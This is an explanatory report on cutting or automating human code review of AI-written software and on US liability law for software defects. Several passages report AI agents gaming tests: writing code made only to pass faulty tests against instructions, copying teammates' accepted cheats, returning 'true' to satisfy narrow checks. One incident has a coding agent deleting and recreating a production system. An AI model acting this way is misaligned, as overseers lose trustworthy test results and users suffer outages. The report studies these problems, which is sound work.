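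Whether people and models miss the same defects matters just as much. A firm that already uses AI review needs to know what fraction of the remaining defects a person would catch. That fraction could be well below the person's usual detection rate if some defects are hard for everyone to find. It could also be higher, because an engineer may know things the model doesn't, such as that batteries die in cold hallways. The case for dropping human review depends largely on this fraction, which can't be determined by comparing people's and models' scores on separate tests.

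### Agents working in teams

Many firms now divide a project among several agents, which can change how carefully each one checks the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. In one setup, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

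Programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis patients than programs built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

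Teams seem to have done worse on the sepsis task mainly because no agent took responsibility for the whole product. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data or to attempt a fix when they noticed harm. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. This explanation fits the recommender less well, and an AI model labelled the transcripts. The goals also conflicted by design, so a low score partly reflects a choice to save money and isn't a count of coding errors.

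Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

Cheating can also spread among AI agents that work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could report the fault or cheat by writing code designed to pass the test, though their instructions forbade this. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

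In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the team's shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A reviewer that good would presumably catch most of the new cheats too, so the risk is greater for firms that let agents merge any code that passes the tests. The result also suggests that hiding rejected code from agents could reduce cheating.

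Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning about the faulty test reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Replacing the agent also helps. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% of agents that cheated without having seen a cheat.

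Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study the older Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't establish how often one appears in a working software team.

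### Machine-checked proof

A firm could skip reading the code if it had a proof that the code was correct. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a separate program checking every step of the proof. It used to be far too expensive for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about twenty person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with Theorem, a verification company.

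Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project works. Developers already test many libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. The short program that calls the library during these tests is a fuzz harness. The project proceeds in four steps:

1. It compiles a library and its harness into one program, with added checks that turn invalid memory use into a crash.
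2. Software generates a theorem stating that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB.
3. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a proof checker called Rocq accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version.

An agent might cheat in the fourth step by rewriting the program so that it trivially cannot crash. The project therefore penalises patches and records them for audit.

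Unlike a fuzzing run, which covers only the inputs it tries, the proof covers every input up to the limit. The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. The checker checks the 600,000 lines, so nobody needs to read them. But the theorem covers only the way the harness calls the library. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens its input, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof succeeds. But if a program opens 64 bytes of data and makes two 40-byte reads, as the library permits, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

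People also have to trust the mathematical model of the processor. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) used AI agents to verify a small operating system called xv6. The work found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the published processor model that the proofs relied on. The proofs show that the system's core does not crash, but not that every process keeps making progress or that one process cannot leak data to another.

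Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaProof Code* that the software behind the messaging service Signal provides specific kinds of secrecy and authentication. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust. Checking those lines is a large job, but far smaller than checking the proof.

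The version of the heating app that froze the flats ran without crashing, so a proof that the app never crashes would not have ruled it out. The firm would need to prove, for example, that the app never relies on a reading more than thirty minutes old. Claude could perhaps prove that quickly, but somebody would first have to realise that old readings were dangerous, and anyone who realised it could also have written an ordinary test. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that choosing what to prove is now the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reaches a similar view and wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the property. A firm that hopes to replace review with proof would still need people to read the specification and look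 for missing requirements.

### The loss from a defect that escapes

A firm can calculate the cost of review from its payroll and AI bills. Benchmarks give usable detection rates for known defects, mostly in short pieces of code and often for models that firms no longer use. The defect rate is harder to estimate because studies count weaknesses per file or per sample and rarely track whether the code later causes harm. The loss per escaped defect is the least certain quantity, and none of these studies measures it in money.

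Severity ratings are a poor replacement for knowing how much harm a defect would cause. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of 27 findings had the wrong severity rating, and that the model had overstated 13 of them. Severity depends on how people deploy the software and what an attacker needs first, which are hard to tell from the code. Even a correct rating gives little information about how many flats use the app or how cold the winter will be.

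Experience is a poor guide too, because losses are so uneven. If one in 100 escaped defects cost outsiders $2 million and the rest cost them nothing, the average loss would be $20,000 per defect. But a firm that let twenty defects escape would have an 82% chance of causing no loss, and its managers might reasonably conclude that review was a waste of money. Even if outsiders did suffer a loss, the firm might not hear about it unless somebody traced the damage to the software and complained.

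A firm can instead calculate how large the average loss from a serious defect must be to justify a review. In the worked example, where the engineer prevents a serious defect in 0.3% of changes, her review is worth its cost to society once the average loss exceeds about $12,700. If AI review has already caught nearly everything and she prevents a defect in only 0.02% of changes, the average loss has to exceed $190,000. One burst pipe might cause more than $12,700 in damage, but a loss above $190,000 would probably require failures in many homes during the same cold week, which is possible when they all run the same app.

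## How development teams decide to cut or automate review

Engineers who explain why their team reads less code mostly say that changes arrive faster than they can read them. They seldom mention the losses a defect might cause others. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announces an AI reviewer, reports that code output per engineer at the company tripled in a year, and that many of its customers' changes get "skims rather than deep reads". Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) lists findings from a retreat run by Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, including that checking code has replaced writing it as the bottleneck, and that the gap between what executives and engineers expect is a bigger risk than any technical limitation.

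### Two studies of developers' views

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 public documents, about four-fifths of them Reddit threads and the rest web articles. An AI model discarded those that weren't about code review, and the researchers drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI coders then labelled each passage. One read neutrally, one looked for ways AI might weaken review, and one for ways it might strengthen it. The researchers used the nearly 5,000 labels to build a causal model by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links.

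Most accounts in the sample start with the volume of AI-written code. Reviewers with too many changes skim them, and over time they tire and care less. Polished AI code looks safe, so reviewers approve it faster. They also have nobody to ask why the code was written that way. A team that skims understands its own product less well, which makes the next review harder. Practitioners disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse.

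These documents contain the opinions of people who chose to publish them, including vendors, and AI may have written some of them. Agarwal and colleagues present their model as a set of claims for others to test.

A study of GitHub projects found that more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. But often the only person who examines an agent's change is the developer who asked for it. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

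*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank between December 2024 and November 2025. The median developer spent about three hours a week on review. Over the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on it, 30% about the same and 23% less. Many developers brought up AI, although the survey didn't focus on it. They typically expected AI to catch routine problems first and people to concentrate on design. One developer doubted that AI could both write and review code, since "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

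Several developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues said that people would still have to review AI-written code so that somebody was responsible for it, and one reason they gave was to avoid lawsuits against the firm. The survey didn't count how many people raised each theme, so it can't show how common this worry is. In the documents that Agarwal and colleagues studied, accountability mostly means responsibility to colleagues, which doesn't depend on the courts. One practitioner wrote that review improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse, because authors then know they are responsible for the result.

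### The argument over reading the code

On 23 July 2026, Robert C. Martin, author of the well-known programming style book *Clean Code*, announced that he read none of the code his AI agents wrote. He said this was the only way to take advantage of their productivity. He relied instead on many kinds of tests and quality measures, including mutation testing, which deliberately alters the code to check whether any test detects the change. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing AI to a compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions. Programmers don't review a compiler's output, and he had learned to trust a properly constrained AI in the same way, "within limits".

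The comparison with a compiler is only partly fair, because a compiler translates an exact text by fixed rules, while an agent has to fill in whatever the request leaves out. The heating app failed because nobody had said what it should do if a sensor went offline and never came back. Mutation testing would probably have missed this too, because it alters existing code, and the app had no code that limited how old a reading could be.

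Martin's checks take back some of the time his agents save. Goldsmith (2026) reports in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* that the agents did small tasks ten to twenty times faster than Martin could, but that he was about five times faster overall once he had imposed all his checks. He also had an agent audit each finished task, and advised people to read the audits very carefully, especially the part about what the agent had not done. In August he still barely looked at the code, because reading it "slows the whole process down".

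Working without default code review predates AI-generated code. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a hardware team that did so. When the paper's author left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were constantly generating and running tests for roughly 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers. That is about 25 machines per person, far more checking than most firms would use to replace a reviewer.

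Seemann (2026) replied to Martin in October in *Releasing AI-generated software*. He noted that Martin had by then "walked back on his harness use", but did not say that Martin had gone back to reading the code. A harness is the set of tools, tests and rules that surround an agent. Seemann also cautioned that people change how they work with AI so quickly that a statement from a few months ago may no longer apply.

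Seemann, a programmer who writes about software engineering, concedes much of Martin's case. He first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then reflected that neither reading code nor human-written tests had ever been foolproof. An automated process therefore only has to be better than the human one. Seemann doesn't think it is better yet, but he sees no inherent barrier.

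He then supposes that unread code comes to have fewer defects than any code people have checked. Some defects will still reach customers, and a few will be serious. If a case goes to court, he expects the judge to look for whoever approved the release and say, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you."

Seemann had made the point more bluntly in March 2026, in *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* He predicts that AI companies will say they never meant people to use their systems unsupervised, managers will say they paid the engineer to understand the technology, and the engineer will take the blame. His example is James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison over the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

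Liang's sentence is poor evidence of what would happen to an engineer who honestly trusted good tests, because Volkswagen's software cheated emissions tests on purpose. The neighbour with the collapsed ceiling would normally sue the heating firm, since employers generally have to pay for their employees' carelessness at work and have more money than they do. Still, an engineer who fears being blamed may insist on reading a change even when the firm expects to pay nothing. Or the firm may keep requiring her signature on every release but give her no time to read the changes. She would then carry the risk Seemann describes, and the neighbour would be no safer.

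### What companies require before a merge

The strictest published rule against human review comes from StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) says that people must neither write the code nor review it. StrongDM's agents at first cheated on narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios of how a customer would use the product and often stored them outside the code, where the agents could not rewrite them. It also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira to run thousands of scenarios an hour. The team measures success as the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user, and an AI model often judges the runs.

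One OpenAI team built a product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) explains that people may review changes but don't have to, and that agents do almost all the reviewing. He argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The policy was reasonable for that product, whose users were mostly OpenAI staff, with a few outside testers. It suits StrongDM less well, because a security flaw in its software could let an intruder into a customer's systems, and fixing the flaw quickly would not undo the intrusion.

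Smaller teams have made similar changes. In Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer at the consultancy writes that a client's team now needs only an AI tool's approval to merge. Google Cloud describes a compromise for teams in distant time zones, where a reviewer approves a change provided it passes its tests, which avoids a twelve-hour wait.

Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Some entire codebases have strict human approval. Several AI reviewers with narrow tasks check each change, and people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's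 claude.ai service. He also reports that Intercom, a customer-service software company, approves 19% of its changes automatically, and that its downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Both companies chose which figures to publish, and Anthropic sells the tools.

Agarwal and colleagues found support for tiers like these among practitioners, who reported that requiring human approval only for important changes shortens waiting times, while requiring it for every change lengthens them. At the heating firm, an engineer would read changes to the boiler logic and nobody would read changes to the colour scheme, which works only if somebody puts the sensor change in the right tier.

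Firms that have publicly restored a human check after a failure are harder to find. The clearest example is Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

### Three incidents

In December 2025, an AWS service that shows customers their spending went down for 13 hours in one region. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the *Financial Times* account, in which engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes on its own. The tool had an operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve its changes. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", though The Stack points out that it did not specify who counts as a peer. Amazon reported that no customers had enquired about the outage.

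In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in a week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one that lasted six hours and blocked checkout for millions of customers. Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that in one of them an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

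Amazon's denial makes this case weak evidence of a company bringing back human sign-off, though people often cite it as an example. According to Amazon, the missing safeguard was a limit on how far one engineer's mistake could spread. Shoppers lost time, and Amazon and its sellers presumably lost orders.

The third incident involved Snowflake, a data-storage company. Goldsmith, whose firm sells automation services, describes a change made on 18 June 2026 that listed GitHub's AI tool Copilot Autofix as a co-author. The change removed a safeguard from an automated script in one of Snowflake's public projects, which let anyone run commands by hiding them in the title of a bug report. Five days later, an AI agent from the security firm Wiz found the flaw while scanning public projects and obtained a password-like token that let it read Snowflake's internal engineering and security records. Snowflake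 fixed the flaw the same day and found from its logs that no other outsider had got in.

Wiz later said that it could not tell whether Autofix had introduced the flaw or only failed to catch it. Goldsmith believes that a person approved the change, and argues that the missing check was an automatic one that blocks any change removing such a safeguard. Snowflake's staff had to repair the script and investigate.

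Neither Amazon's statements nor Goldsmith's account mentions a lawsuit or compensation, and there is no sign that anyone was legally liable. Apart from the merchants and shoppers in March, few outsiders seem to have lost much. But these cases are a skewed sample, because journalists quickly notice when a famous shop stops taking orders, while a homeowner with a burst pipe may never learn that software was involved.

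### Whether liability affects the decision

There is little direct evidence that liability affects how much teams review code. Engineers who cut or automate review nearly always cite speed and a shortage of reviewers. Martin wanted the productivity, and Lopopolo wanted to avoid waiting. Tessl, which sells tools for reviewing agent-written code, reports how Lopopolo's team came to trust code it had not read. By his account, the team had no choice after a third engineer joined and changes arrived faster than it could review them. McCarthy does not discuss who would pay if StrongDM's software failed.

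There is also little evidence that competition leads teams to cut review. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant whom Rogelberg interviewed, said that "everybody is going to deploy AI" and that firms that don't may become obsolete. Fear of becoming obsolete is a plausible motive for cutting review, but Olejnik is one outsider giving his opinion, and no manager in these accounts reports dropping review because a rival had.

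The law appears in some policies, mostly as regulation. Clinton's phrase "regulated or truly critical code" implies that legal rules partly determine which changes people read at Anthropic. Anthropic also advises customers on separation of duties, the principle that whoever makes a change should not approve it. GitHub can count an AI tool's approval towards the required number, so a firm that needs a person's approval has to configure GitHub to require one. Auditors can then use the record of changes as evidence. But such rules require a check in advance and apply even if nothing goes wrong, so they are not evidence that a firm is worried about paying damages to people its software harms.

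Human review of agents' changes recovered on GitHub, and bad experiences with unread code seem a more likely cause than liability. The recovery was complete by early 2026, before the new EU directive applied, and many public projects have no paying customers. However, Agarwal and colleagues did not establish a cause.

Liability may still influence these decisions even though firms don't mention it when they explain them. Firms that expect to pay for almost none of the harm have no reason to bring it up, so we would expect this silence if the share of harm they bear, s, were close to zero. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) observes that the disclaimers on AI-built products are virtually identical to those that software firms have used for decades, even where no person has looked at the code. A firm with such a disclaimer may have dealt with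 liability once, when a lawyer drafted the contract, leaving its engineers no need to think about it when they decide what to review.

A shortage of reviewers and a low s can also combine to discourage review. In the worked example, an extra $38 of human review prevented $60 of harm, which put the strict liability threshold at 63%. If waiting for the engineer costs the firm another $22 per change in delayed releases, the threshold rises to 100%, and even a firm that paid for all the harm would gain nothing from her review. With a shorter queue, the same firm might respond to a rise in s. An engineer may therefore be right to blame the queue, even if the firm never hired a second reviewer because its liability was low. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar products whose makers face different liability, which neither the survey nor the study of 3,100 documents does.

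## Why US law seldom makes software makers pay for defects

American software firms usually pay for almost none of the harm their errors cause. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, reviewed the case law and found that software makers sometimes face tort claims when faulty code injures someone, but face essentially no liability when it only costs people money, through a shutdown, a data breach or a ransomware attack.

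Whether a claim succeeds depends mostly on whether the claimant accepted a licence and what kind of loss it suffered. In the heating example, the letting company accepted a licence, and part of its loss is rent refunds, so its claim faces nearly every legal obstacle.

### The licence

The letting company would start with its contract. Courts usually apply Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) to software licences. The UCC is a model law that nearly every state has enacted, and Article 2 covers sales of goods.

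Article 2 lets a seller use a clearly visible disclaimer to remove the unwritten promise that a product is fit for ordinary use. The seller can also cap the amount it owes and exclude consequential loss, which is loss that follows from the product's failure, such as the rent refunds, rather than the value of the product itself. A court can refuse to enforce an exclusion that is unconscionable, which roughly means grossly unfair. Under the UCC, an exclusion is presumed unconscionable if it covers injury to a person from consumer goods, but not if it covers commercial loss.

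An explicit promise, such as one to keep every flat above 8 °C, would help the letting company more, but few vendors make such promises. Musser cites a 2008 article in which Michael Scott reported that no published decision had unequivocally found a software vendor in breach of an express warranty.

### Mortenson v. Timberline

*MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), decided by the Supreme Court of Washington, shows how a licence can defeat a claim. Mortenson, a nationwide building contractor, had used Timberline's program for preparing bids since at least 1990. In July 1993 it ordered eight copies of a newer version through a local dealer. Its purchase order set out the price and some support terms but did not limit liability.

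Timberline's software arrived with a licence printed on each pouch of disks and inside the manuals. Customers accepted the terms by using the program, and could return it for a refund if they disagreed. The licence excluded lost profits and all other consequential damages, whether the claim was in contract, negligence or strict liability. It also capped Timberline's liability at the licence fee.

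In December, Mortenson used the program to bid for work at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. The program displayed the same error message 19 times that day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then found its bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended.

After Mortenson sued for breach of warranty, an internal Timberline memo came to light. Seven weeks before the order, Timberline's staff had recorded a bug that appeared only under four conditions and concluded that it did not seem to be a major problem. Other customers had apparently run into it, and some had received a newer version.

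To recover its loss, Mortenson had to show either that the licence was not part of the contract or that the cap was unconscionable. It argued that the signed purchase order was the whole contract and that it had never seen the licence. The court assumed that Mortenson had not seen the licence but still ruled for Timberline, because Mortenson had agreed to the terms by using the software. The court followed *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a federal appeals court enforced terms packed inside a software box because the buyer could read them and return the product. An earlier decision, *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991), had declined to enforce terms that came with the software, but the buyer there was a reseller that had twice refused to sign similar terms.

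The court also found the cap fair. It judged the cap as of the day the parties made the contract, so a hidden bug that surfaced later could not make the cap unconscionable. The terms were in capital letters, and Mortenson was an experienced commercial buyer.

Justice Sanders dissented. He thought the dealer had accepted Mortenson's offer by signing the purchase order, so the licence that arrived later was only a proposal to change a finished contract. He would have sent the case back to decide whether Mortenson had ever agreed to the change. His seems the more natural reading of what the two companies did, though Mortenson had used Timberline's licensed software for years and could hardly have been surprised to find a licence in the box.

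Mortenson's true loss is uncertain, because it might not have won the job with a bid $1.95 million higher. If it did lose the full amount, and if the eight copies cost $10,000 (an invented figure), Timberline would have paid at most about 0.5% of the loss. In the worked example, even AI review was not worth buying when the software maker's share of the loss was that low.

Customers today typically must click "I agree" before they can use a program, and a recorded click is better evidence of agreement than Timberline had. The homeowner who tapped through the heating app's terms will normally be bound by them if the screen made it reasonably clear that she was accepting a contract.

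### The failed uniform law

Article 2 of the UCC long predates software licensing, and in the 1990s lawyers tried to write a law that suited software better. The American Law Institute and a national conference that writes model laws for the states began drafting the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) as a new article of the UCC. The institute withdrew, and the conference finished it alone in 1999 as a separate act.

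UCITA would have made a software maker liable for errors by default, but a maker could override this in its standard licence. Opponents thought it favoured the industry. Programmers who gave their software away also worried that they might have no effective way to impose a licence, and so would carry the liability that commercial makers had disclaimed.

Virginia and Maryland adopted UCITA in 2000, but no other state did. Several states, including Iowa and North Carolina, passed laws to shield their residents from it, and in 2003 its sponsors stopped seeking the American Bar Association's approval. Customers gained little from its defeat, because courts were already enforcing licences under the old law, as in the *Mortenson* decision of 2000.

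### The economic loss rule

If the letting company can recover nothing under the contract, it might sue in negligence instead. But the economic loss rule ordinarily bars tort claims for pure economic loss, such as the company's rent refunds.

Musser explains that courts justify the rule differently for strangers and for contracting parties. One careless act can cost many strangers money, and a duty to all of them could bankrupt even a rich defendant. Contracting parties could have agreed in advance who would pay, and a tort claim would let one of them escape the bargain. Most software that does not control a machine can cause only financial loss, so the rule comes close to a general immunity for the makers of such software.

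Courts still apply the economic loss doctrine. CDK Global supplies software that car dealerships use for sales, parts and repairs. When a cyberattack cut off access, Mills, a dealership, could not do business for an extended period. Its insurer paid for the loss and then sued CDK. *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation*, an account by the law firm White and Williams, reports that in 2025 a federal court in Illinois dismissed the negligence claims because lost profits are purely economic, but let the contract claim continue.

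In February 2026, Oregon's Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of negligence claims over stolen health records. According to Mealey's *Oregon Appeals Panel Affirms Trial Court’s Dismissal Of Health Data Breach Case* (2026), the patient who sued had alleged only economic loss and had not shown a special relationship with the defendant or a separate statutory duty.

Even physical damage to a machine can count as economic loss. Claims Journal's *Economic Loss Rule Bars Insurer Recovery for Utility’s Damaged Turbine* (2020) describes a power company's turbine that was damaged when a bug in software installed by Emerson shut off its lubricating oil as it slowed down. The repair cost about $8.35 million. The insurers sued Emerson and lost, because in Texas a commercial buyer cannot sue in tort for damage only to the product it bought.

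The rule does not bar every claim, and states apply it differently. In 2014, a federal judge in a case about a data breach at the retailer Target reviewed the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not bar the claims outright in six of them. *Negligence* (2026), a report on a ransomware case, quotes a judge who found the claim before him factually different from the data breach precedents the defendants relied on. He granted their motions to dismiss only in part.

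White and Williams advise insurers' lawyers to look for any property damage, since even a small amount could support a tort claim. The letting company's burst pipes and soaked floors are damage to property other than the app, so the rule should not bar a claim for them. The rent refunds for flats that only went cold are still hard to recover. But a licence like Timberline's also excludes negligence claims, so it could defeat both claims.

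### Product, service or information

The homeowner would prefer strict liability, but it applies only to products, so she first has to persuade the court that an app is a product.

The most quoted remark on the question comes from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the publisher. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ideas in a book are not a product, reasoning that strict liability for ideas could discourage people from sharing them.

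The readers had pointed out that several courts treated aeronautical charts as products. The judges answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the field guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. They said software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be another such tool. This favours the homeowner, since an app that runs a boiler is much more like a compass than a field guide. But the case was about a book, so the remark about software was not part of the ruling and does not bind later courts. Musser cites a survey of conflicting decisions and notes that courts have mostly allowed claims where the code was closely tied to a physical product.

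Persuading a court that software is a product can also hurt a claimant. The insurer in the CDK case argued that CDK owed a higher duty, like an accountant's, to fit the economic loss rule's exception for professional malpractice. The court answered that CDK "provides software, and software is a product", so the exception did not apply. The economic loss rule bars claims for lost money if software is a product, but treating it as a service rules out strict liability, and the malpractice exception then helps only if the court also accepts programmers as professionals. Legislators could settle the question by statute, as a New Jersey proposal reported in EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* would do for chatbots.

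### Attackers and missed updates

Suppose a criminal used a security hole in the app to switch off the boilers, and the flats froze. The claimant has to show that the heating firm had a duty to guard against the crime, and that the criminal's act did not break the chain of causation between the firm's mistake and the damage.

Tort law rarely makes one person responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing. Musser compares software makers with landlords, who are a partial exception. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord knew about a series of assaults in the shared parts of a building but had stopped employing a doorman. After a tenant was attacked, the court held the landlord liable and tied the duty to the landlord's knowledge of the earlier assaults. By analogy, the letting company would want evidence that the heating firm knew of similar attacks on heating apps.

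Plaintiffs fare no better under product liability law. Courts have rejected claims against the makers of bullets used in a mass shooting, fertiliser used in a terrorist bomb, and painkillers that someone poisoned after manufacture. AI companies now make the same kind of argument. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

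A software maker can blame a customer who had not installed a fix that the maker had already released. Most states reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault. A customer who was 40% at fault for a $20,000 loss would recover $12,000, and in many states a customer who was mostly at fault would recover nothing.

Customers sometimes have good reason to delay installing a patch. According to a class action by some owners of Intel processors, Intel found a vulnerability in some of its processors that it could fix only with a patch that slowed them by up to 50%. A court dismissed the owners' negligence claims in 2024 under the economic loss rule. Musser treats it as an open question whether a person who refuses such a patch and then suffers an attack should lose the right to compensation. The heating app installs its own updates, so its maker would have little basis for blaming the customer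 for a missing patch.

### Proving a lack of care

The neighbour with the broken wrist avoids most of these problems. She accepted no licence, her loss is physical, and nobody attacked the app. But if the court won't apply strict liability, she has to prove negligence, which requires evidence of what a careful maker would have done.

In a case against a surgeon, other surgeons can testify about accepted practice. Software has no equivalent body of licensed practitioners, since anybody may write and sell it. Published guidance leaves a lot to judgement. The *Secure Software Development Framework*, from the US government's standards institute, says that not all of its practices suit every case and that organisations should choose among them according to risk. Musser also cites a study of settlements with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which found that the agency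 requires a fairly consistent minimum of security practices. That minimum is little help to someone whose ceiling fell in because the software mishandled a dead sensor, which is an ordinary error rather than a security flaw.

An error alone is weak evidence that a software maker was negligent, because all sizeable programs contain undiscovered errors. One study that Musser cites found that the median vulnerability went unnoticed for several years. Errors are usually cheap to fix once found, so the dispute is over how much the maker should have spent looking for them.

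Even when someone has died, a claim can fail because the technical evidence is inadequate. In *Graves v. CAS Medical Systems* (2012), a South Carolina case, a family whose baby had died blamed faulty software for the failure of the baby's monitor alarm. They claimed the design was defective, so they did not have to prove carelessness, but the court found their expert testimony inadequate on what it called "complex issues of computer science". It accepted that a similar claim with better evidence could succeed.

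The neighbour's expert would find mixed evidence on whether code review is customary. Most agent-written changes on GitHub now get some human review, but some well-known companies openly let agents merge code that nobody has read. A firm can follow custom and still be found negligent. Musser notes that even for professionals, following custom creates only a presumption of reasonable care, which a jury can reject in exceptional circumstances. Even if most heating firms left their boiler code unread, the neighbour could argue that they were all careless.

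### The reasons for limited liability

Defenders of this arrangement argue that contracts let business buyers price the risk. The US Supreme Court took this view in *East River v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ship turbines, reasoning that commercial parties can set their own terms. Mortenson's loss fits the argument quite well. The contractor knew how much money depended on each bid, could have checked the total by hand, and had 19 warnings. If Timberline had been liable for every customer's bids, it would have had to charge far more, including to customers who did check.

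Critics reply that hardly anybody negotiates a software licence. Musser thinks even large customers are unlikely to get better terms, and points out that they usually cannot inspect the source code or tell how carefully the maker worked. Without that information, buyers cannot factor the risk into the price. The Washington court quoted an official comment on the UCC that describes exclusions as "merely an allocation of unknown or undeterminable risks", but Timberline had known about this bug before the sale. The pricing argument also doesn't apply to the neighbour, who had no part in setting the price.

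Another defence is that errors are unavoidable, because no maker can test a program in every situation where it will be used. Critics answer that negligence law has never required perfection. A doctor, for example, is not liable for failing to cure a patient, only for treatment that falls below the profession's standard.

Musser contrasts two disasters that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In 2017, Russian state-backed hackers hid destructive code in a Ukrainian company's accounting software. The company almost certainly could not have prevented this. In 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that experts said had probably skipped routine checks. Releasing it to 1% of users first would have avoided most of the damage. Courts applying a negligence rule could treat the two companies differently. Because some errors are inevitable, there is reason to prefer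 negligence to strict liability, but little reason to reject both.

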